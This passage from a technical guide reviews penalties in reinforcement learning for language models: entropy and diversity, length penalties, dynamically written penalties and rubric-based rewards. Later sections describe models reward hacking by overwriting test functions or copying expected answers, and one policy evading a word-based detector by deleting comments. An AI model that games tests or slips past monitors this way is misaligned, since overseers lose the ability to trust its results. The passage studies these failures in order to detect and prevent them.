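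Group size also mattered. After 100 training steps, Mistral-Small-24B was about 6 points more accurate with 32 responses per problem than with eight. Training was unstable with one or four responses per problem.

A strict format does no harm if the model already produces it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) rewarded only right answers placed between two tags. With a suitable prompt, the base model used the tags in most responses from the start and quickly learned to use them reliably. In training that includes open-ended text, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives one point for the right format, and a reward model scores open-ended answers from −5 to 5. If the two are simply added, a good answer in the wrong format can still score higher than a poor one in the right format, which was impossible in the experiment with the boxes.

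### Entropy and success over many attempts

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i. The entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that the average entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a choice between two tokens, that is like the likelier token's probability rising from about 95% to about 99%.

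Ordinary training lowers entropy because it reinforces the responses that succeed, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with a positive advantage are the main cause. A drop in entropy during training with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, unless someone has also trained the same model without the penalty.

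*DLER* traces part of the drop to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit affected only about 1 per cent of tokens, but these included many words that start new lines of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". When the researchers raised the upper limit, entropy recovered after an initial fall, even with the length penalty still in place. They also tested a model that another team had trained with a different length penalty, Laser-DE. It had far fewer high-entropy positions than the original model, but it solved 55.2 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, against 55.4 for the original, with fewer than half the tokens.

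A narrower policy can score just as well on a single attempt, so the harm from narrowing may show up only over many attempts. *DLER* compares its trained models with the originals on AIME 2024 under a generous limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Target over many attempts | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 29.8% | 80.0% | 64 |
| 1.5B, DLER | 34.4% | 80.0% | 128 |
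| 7B, original | 55.4% | 83.3% | 16 |
| 7B, DLER | 55.6% | 83.3% | 256 |

The paper correctly presents these figures as a saving in time. The larger DLER model needed 85 seconds per problem to reach the target, while the original needed 221 because its responses were much longer. But the DLER model needed 16 times as many attempts, although it was equally accurate on the first attempt. One would expect this if the trained model tried fewer different approaches to the hardest problems. The evidence is weak, since one or two hard problems out of 30 could account for the difference. Training without a length penalty might also have had this effect. Under limits of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, the DLER models did better than the originals for every number of attempts from 1 to 128, but these limits cut off many of the original models' responses.

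*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) found no loss. Its length penalty compares correct responses only with other correct ones, and the trained model had higher pass@k than the baseline on two mathematics tests for every k from 1 to 16. Developers can also combine a length penalty with a search for variety. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) describes a method that controls length and branches where the meaning of the next step is uncertain. With a small Llama model, more branching raised average pass@8 from 26.4 to 31.0 per cent.

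A model that writes random words has high entropy, so high entropy isn't valuable in itself. In an example from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), two methods for encouraging exploration produced a wide range of solutions to a problem, but all of them were wrong.

### Variety of wording and variety of ideas

Open-ended text has no right answers, so studies of it measure how much outputs differ. Lexical diversity is variety of wording, and its simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so a length penalty can raise it without making the writing more varied. Paech and colleagues use a score that avoids most of this problem, partly by counting different words within a moving window of 500 tokens.

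Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. To measure it, researchers use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) defines the distance between two texts as

d = (1 − cos θ)/2

where θ is the angle between their embeddings. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. It counts only texts that do what the task requires, because a nonsensical text may be far from all the others and would make the set look varied.

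Diversity of words and diversity of plots can move in opposite directions. Ten stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter could share few words, while ten stories with different plots could all describe hearts hammering against ribs. Paech and colleagues found that their training left lexical diversity almost unchanged, which showed that the model had not lost vocabulary, but they did not measure whether its plots had become more alike.

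*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does measure ideas, by how many genres, tones and styles a model's stories cover and by the distance between their embeddings. Its training tended to make stories shorter, so the researchers added a penalty for brevity:

penalty = max(0, 1 − L/L_avg)

L is the story's length and L_avg is the average length before training. A story half the average length loses half a point, and a longer-than-average story loses nothing. The penalty kept the average length close to its original level, and the resulting model did best on quality and on coverage of genres, tones and styles. Since the same training also rewarded diversity directly, the result shows only that a model trained with a length penalty can still write varied stories. The researchers acknowledge that variation in length can also be a desirable kind of diversity.

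### When a penalty widens the range

A penalty on an overused pattern can make a model's outputs more varied. In the earlier example of one sentence written in four ways, the em dash version started with a probability of one half. The table shows how a penalty changes the entropy of the choice among the four versions if training reaches its optimum. The last column gives the number of equally likely versions that would have the same entropy.

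| Penalty (λ/β) | Em dash | Entropy | Equivalent number of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Without limit | 0% | 0.94 | 2.6 |

A moderate penalty makes the four forms more equally common, while banning the dash leaves only three. A developer who wants variety should therefore make the dash about as common as each alternative. Even then, only the punctuation varies, because all four forms express the same idea.

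Training without penalties can narrow outputs drastically. For example, almost all the stories from Baldo and colleagues' unpenalised policy had the same theme. Some bans have widened the range of outputs, including the ban on each model's favourite character names.

Two penalties on repetition in mathematics training had opposite results. *MiroMind-M1* penalises a response more heavily the earlier it starts to repeat itself. Training was steadier with this penalty, and the researchers credit it with keeping the policy from collapsing into a narrow set of outputs. *HAPO* (2025) penalises a response by the share of its tokens that belong to repeated three-token sequences. Adding this penalty shortened responses but lowered accuracy by about 5, 8 and 9 per cent on three benchmarks.

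The second penalty was probably too broad. A derivation has to repeat expressions such as "x + 1" from line to line, and a correct solution with half its tokens in repeated sequences loses half a point out of one. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest counting longer sequences.

### Penalties at the start and later

If a penalty does harm by making good responses rare before the model has learned from them, introducing it late should reduce the harm. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 without a length score at first, then added one. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes a schedule that rewards length early in training, then replaces the reward with a penalty that grows gradually. The paper reports that this schedule often matches or beats the accuracy of a fixed penalty, with responses of similar or shorter length.

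Its mathematical argument for the schedule is less convincing. Let Acc(L) be the model's accuracy when it writes L tokens, and suppose accuracy rises with length up to some point and then stays level. A fixed penalty trains the model to maximise Acc(L) − λL, so it stops where one more token would add exactly λ to accuracy. This is always before accuracy levels off, so the model is less accurate than it could be. But a penalty introduced late has the same optimum if it ends at the same λ. Any lasting benefit of the schedule must come from what the model learns during training, which the equation leaves out.

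Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that early narrowing can last. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Mistral-Small-24B to imitate a general set of example answers. The best average score it later reached was 49.6 per cent with no imitation training, 44.6 per cent after 20 steps and 33.5 per cent after 2,000. The experiment used no penalty, and the imitation may have directly damaged the model's mathematical ability, so this is only indirect evidence about when to penalise.

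*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found contrasting evidence when it tracked how length related to correctness during training with two kinds of length penalty. At first, shorter responses were more often right, so penalizing length also favoured correct answers. This advantage weakened as training went on, and accuracy on the training problems fell faster with a larger λ. This suggests that a length penalty helps most early in training and should then be relaxed.

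The two findings may apply to models at different starting points. A model that already writes overly long reasoning can cut redundant text from the start of training, whereas a model that has not yet learned the task may need to be free to try long solutions. Neither paper tests this directly.

A developer can avoid scheduling a penalty in advance by tying it to what the model has already achieved. *ExpThink* (2026) records the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem and tightens the length budget only when a shorter one appears. Over 300 training steps, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from about 6,600 tokens to 1,800. Because the model has already produced a correct solution of the recorded length, the budget is less likely to require a solution that the model never samples. *SIRI* repeatedly tightens and loosens its length limit, so the model regularly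 has room for longer solutions again. Like *ExpThink*, the multiplicative penalty of Li and colleagues needs no schedule, and chat answers trained under it first grew and then shortened.

Baldo and colleagues come closest to testing whether the timing of penalties matters for open-ended text. Their method adds penalties during training, so replies beginning with "Okay" became more common until a penalty covered them. They compared this method with training without penalties, but not with training that applied the same penalties from the first step.

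## Ways to design and check a penalty

In Dynalize, a method by Baldo and colleagues, a language model writes the penalties during training, so nobody has to predict the policy's faults. Its results are among the better evidence that penalties can improve open-ended text.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open chat model, on two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote the counsellor's next reply for a private set of 10,000 conversation samples, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories for 12,414 public prompts, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

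Every five steps, GLM 5.2, the model that writes the penalties, reads 32 sampled responses. The input marks which ones scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those. The model must describe faults that higher-scoring responses have and that make the text worse for a reader. Each proposal needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check discards any that overlap with an existing penalty. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response, and each penalty that applies subtracts half a point. A reply that opens with filler, asks two questions and adds a lecture therefore loses 1.5 points. The method removes a penalty when no response in a step triggers it. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed on the list until the end.

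The table compares this with training on the reward model alone. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. "Late average" is the average over the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Measure | Reward model only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, late average | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
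| EQ-Bench, late average | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Reward model's score, counselling | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Reward model's score, stories | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalised policies scored lower with the reward models and higher on the outside benchmarks. Stopping the unpenalised runs at their best checkpoints would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point benchmark difference in counselling and 2.9 of the 4.8 points in writing. The penalties also let training continue without a large decline.

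The biggest improvement in counselling was in MindEval's score for natural, untemplated replies, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. This fits the list of faults, which mostly concern the manner of a reply rather than its clinical content.

Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost all stories contained "galactic". In the reasoning, which was not scored, the share of texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the story prompts came from, grew from 1 to 59 per cent.

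More than 90 per cent of the unpenalised counselling replies had at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize identified over its whole run, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The benchmark scores are better evidence of improvement, because the judge that counted these faults also applied the penalties in training, and its counts could miss faults that training had made harder for it to detect.

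### Differences from a fixed word list

A fixed list matches strings, whereas Dynalize's judge reads a description of the fault together with the conversation. One penalty covers replies that use em dashes to insert asides between nearly every clause. Baldo and colleagues print four replies from the penalised policy. Three contain one em dash each, so a ban on the character would have penalised them. The judge can also use context, such as whether the patient asked how a breathing exercise works.

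The list also changes as the policy changes. In creative writing, the method added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, later removed it, and added it again in different words at step 45. A fixed list would have kept the penalty throughout, which might have been better here, but it would not have covered habits that first appeared late in training.

The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters, because no run used a fixed list. No run varied the deduction either. It was half a point in both tasks, although the two reward models' scores differed greatly in scale, so it may have been a large deduction in counselling and a small one in writing.

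Once a developer has a list of faults, they can train the reward model to give lower scores to replies that contain them. Baldo and colleagues tried this with about 15,000 new pairs of replies. The preferred reply in each pair had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the rejected one triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model, which predicted preferences about as accurately as the old one (78.6 against 78.5 per cent). When they trained the policy with the new reward model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell.

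The new run, with penalties on, produced a list of 15 faults, which the researchers describe as mostly different from those in the first run. One is replying in only a word or two, such as "Night.", the opposite of the padding that filled the first list. But at least six closely match earlier faults, including stacked questions, restating the patient's words and explaining the clinical rationale. The new reward model apparently still rewarded some of the old faults as well as new ones.

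Training on longer exchanges, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, made repetition across replies visible to the reward model. MindEval scores still fell without penalties and stayed high with them.

These findings come from one run per condition, and each run trained on a single task. The researchers expect that training on many tasks at once could produce faults that are harder to detect. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and the researchers checked only the counselling results with judges other than the model that wrote the penalties. Other teams can't repeat the counselling experiment exactly, because the conversations and the reward model are private. Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the sampled responses.

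### Rubrics that reward additions

Many developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist written for a particular prompt. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. The criteria have weights, which are negative for behaviour to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

R = Σ w_i s_i / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if not. Results below 0 count as 0.

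Because the formula adds up the points for all criteria, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a question about a medicine has a rubric with four points for the correct dose, two each for mentioning side effects, storage and a pharmacist, and minus one for padding. A short answer that gives only the correct dose scores 4/10, or 0.4. A padded answer that covers the other three topics but omits the dose scores (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5, so training rewards it more. The penalty for padding would have to exceed two points for the short answer to score higher.

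Existing rubrics put little weight on what to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, compared with 8.6 per cent for those that check whether claims are true or whether something is absent.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with such rubrics and a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

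The rubrics' lack of penalties is a plausible explanation, since many criteria rewarded adding material and few rewarded leaving it out. But Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not train with extra negative criteria, and they ran each configuration only once.

They also found that the problem was much worse with a weak judge. Among criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit from GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common error, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. A judge could make the same error with a penalty for "a long and irrelevant opening" by flagging any long opening, so each description should name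 only one behaviour.

### Changing the criteria at random

If a rubric never changes during training, the policy has time to learn its weak points. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72 per cent. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

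Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every step and score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

On the medical task, ignoring 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most also did worse than making no change.

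Random omission might help because it adds more noise to a lead that comes from one criterion than to a lead spread across several. Suppose a response leads its group's average by several points, and criterion k contributes c_k of them. If training ignores each criterion independently with probability f, the average lead is (1 − f) Σ c_k, so every lead shrinks by the same proportion. The variance of the lead is f(1 − f) Σ c_k², which depends on how the points are spread. With f at 0.5, a four-point lead shrinks to two on average, with a standard deviation of 2 if it came from one criterion and 1 if it came equally from four. The noisier lead may take longer to learn. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

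Randomly ignoring criteria during training works less well when two criteria reward the same thing. If training ignores each one independently half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of steps. Grouping them and omitting them together raises this to half, and it improved the scores further. Duplicate penalties punish the same behaviour twice, so Dynalize checks for overlap before it adds a penalty.

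In the medical runs, the best checkpoint scored about the same with and without omission, so the benefit of omission was that scores declined more slowly. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test penalties separately. If training also ignored penalties at random, a known fault would sometimes go unpenalized, and a slower decline might not justify that when the fault is serious.

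### Penalising a response or leaving it out

When a detector flags a response, the developer can subtract points from it or exclude it from the update. In the following group of two successes and two failures, the detector has flagged one success. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Response | Reward | Advantage, no detector | Advantage, penalty of 1 | Advantage, exclusion |
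|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged success | 1 | +0.50 | −0.25 | None |
| Other success | 1 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Each failure | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

The penalty makes the flagged response less likely, while excluding the response from training only avoids reinforcing it. If the detector flags a good response by mistake, the penalty trains the model to avoid that response, whereas exclusion only loses a training example.

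Researchers compared penalizing answers flagged as cheating with excluding them from training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let it pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a detector, the trained model cheated on about 79 per cent of evaluation problems. With a perfect detector, it cheated on roughly zero per cent under the penalty and 0.9 per cent under exclusion. Under exclusion, the model increasingly tried to overwrite the tests even when its code was correct, because the detector flagged only answers that passed by cheating.

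The trade-off was clearer with imperfect detectors. Cheating rose above 20 per cent in four exclusion runs and one penalty run, but at equal detector accuracy, exclusion did slightly less harm to the model's ability to solve the problems. A penalty based on a language-model judge still worked when the judge was right only about half the time during training, because it caught most of the cheating, but the model learned less about programming. With the same judge, two of three exclusion runs ended in cheating. There were only three runs per setting, and the results varied widely.

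### What the detector measures

A detector can be accurate at first and fail once its score becomes part of the reward. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could pass the visible tests by copying the expected answers into its code. They tested several detectors as penalties, subtracting λ times each detector's score from a reward of 1 for passing.

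One detector looked only at which words the program contained. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a cheating program a higher score than an honest one, fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240. By then the policy had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating programs, and the detector missed 339 of 344 of them. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of the passing programs.

HackTrace instead reads the policy's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. It was trained on programs labelled for attempted cheating, whether or not the attempt succeeded. It flagged 96 per cent of the cheating programs from the run with the word-based penalty. When its score was used as the penalty, with λ at 2 or 10, the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

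Detectors of visible text can work. A penalty based on 22 features of the finished files, such as changes to the tests and copied answers, kept cheating at 1.2 per cent over 240 steps. With only seven of those features, the cheating rate was 10.5 per cent after 120 steps. A policy can delete comments and still cheat, but it is harder to change all 22 features without changing how the program works.

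How well the detectors worked also depended on their labels. In problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, while those trained on all attempts scored between 0.96 and 1.00. A developer training a detector for empty statements should likewise label them in all answers, including those the reward model scored poorly.

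Jiang and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. These figures come from one of their training set-ups, averaged over steps 20 to 120.

| λ | Cheating among passing programs | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

With the penalty at λ = 0.5, a program caught cheating still earns about half a point, more than an honest program that fails, so training continues to favour cheating. At λ = 1, the results improved with time, and cheating reached zero between steps 260 and 360. A developer who ran only a short trial might have rejected a penalty that would have worked.

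Several features of these experiments may not carry over to open-ended text. Hidden tests can reveal that a program is wrong, but no such test exists for a condolence letter. A very large λ is reasonable for behaviour that nobody wants, but most stock phrases have legitimate uses. A fault can also be reworded in many more ways in prose than in code. Labels for prose are also less reliable. The two researchers who marked annoying uses of "rather than" seldom agreed.

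Developers can test a judge under controlled conditions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a known bias to a judge and then train a policy on its scores, so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit that bias.

### A worked check of one penalty

The developer in the earlier example wants to subtract half a point from every answer that contains "it is important to note". The numbers are invented, but the procedure would suit most penalties on wording.

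The developer first defines the real fault as a sentence that a reader could delete without losing anything relevant to the question. Two people apply this definition to 200 answers from the current model. They agree that 85 answers have the fault, and 45 of these contain the phrase. Another 15 answers use the phrase for something the reader needs, such as a warning that two medicines interact. The proposed rule would miss 40 of the 85 faulty answers, and a quarter of its deductions would fall on good uses. If the two people had disagreed about most of the answers, the developer would have needed to revise the definition before training on it.

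The developer next lists forms likely to replace the phrase, such as "keep in mind", "it's worth remembering", "of course, every case is different", and a closing line advising that circumstances vary. The developer can find more without any training by blocking the phrase during generation and reading a few hundred answers. The substitutes that appear most often are the most likely to become more common under a penalty. The model might also drop useful warnings along with the phrase, so the developer prepares 100 questions whose answers need a warning to check for this.

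The developer then trains the same starting model with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, using three random seeds for each value. The runs at zero show what training does without the penalty. The developer has each trained policy answer new questions, because a fixed audit set can't show what that policy writes. In the answers, the developer measures the phrase and its substitutes, as well as length, refusals, common openings, factual accuracy and stated confidence.

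People also read the answers without knowing which policy wrote them or which phrase is being tested. They see two answers to the same question in random order, one from a run with the penalty set to zero and one from a penalised run. They choose the better answer and underline any sentence they would cut, which can reveal substitutes missing from the list. They also read 50 answers from each policy in one sitting, because a repeated opening is hard to notice from a single answer.

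The table gives some of the results, with 400 answers for each value of λ and the 100 questions about warnings counted separately.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the phrase | 30% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Answers with a listed substitute | 8% | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Answers with a sentence readers would cut | 42% | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| Needed warnings present | 92% | 91% | 84% | 71% |
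| Average length in tokens | 240 | 238 | 231 | 214 |
| Readers prefer it to λ = 0 | – | 52% | 49% | 43% |

At λ = 0.5 the phrase almost disappears, but the share of answers from which readers would cut a sentence only falls from 42 to 38 per cent. With samples of this size, that drop could easily be chance. At λ = 1, the loss of warnings is too large to be chance, and readers tend to prefer the unpenalised answers. The developer should reject the rule at every strength tested, although λ = 1 would have looked best on a phrase count alone.

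A better candidate is a judge that reads both the definition of the fault and the user's question, so the developer repeats the runs with one. At λ = 0.5, readers now find a sentence to cut in only 18 per cent of answers, and 90 of the 100 needed warnings remain. The developer also has people check the judge's decisions on answers from the end of training, because the word-based detector in the programming experiment was accurate only at the beginning. If the judge's decisions still match theirs and the other measures have not changed much, the penalty is worth using.

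Before using the penalty, the developer writes down when to remove it. The developer will remove it if a later check finds fewer than 85 of the 100 warnings, or if the share of answers with a sentence to cut rises back above 35 per cent. The penalty can also be removed once it is no longer needed. A low count of the fault doesn't prove this, because the penalty may be keeping the count low, so the developer does a short training run at λ = 0. If the empty sentences return, the reward still favours them, and the penalty should stay until someone corrects the underlying reward.
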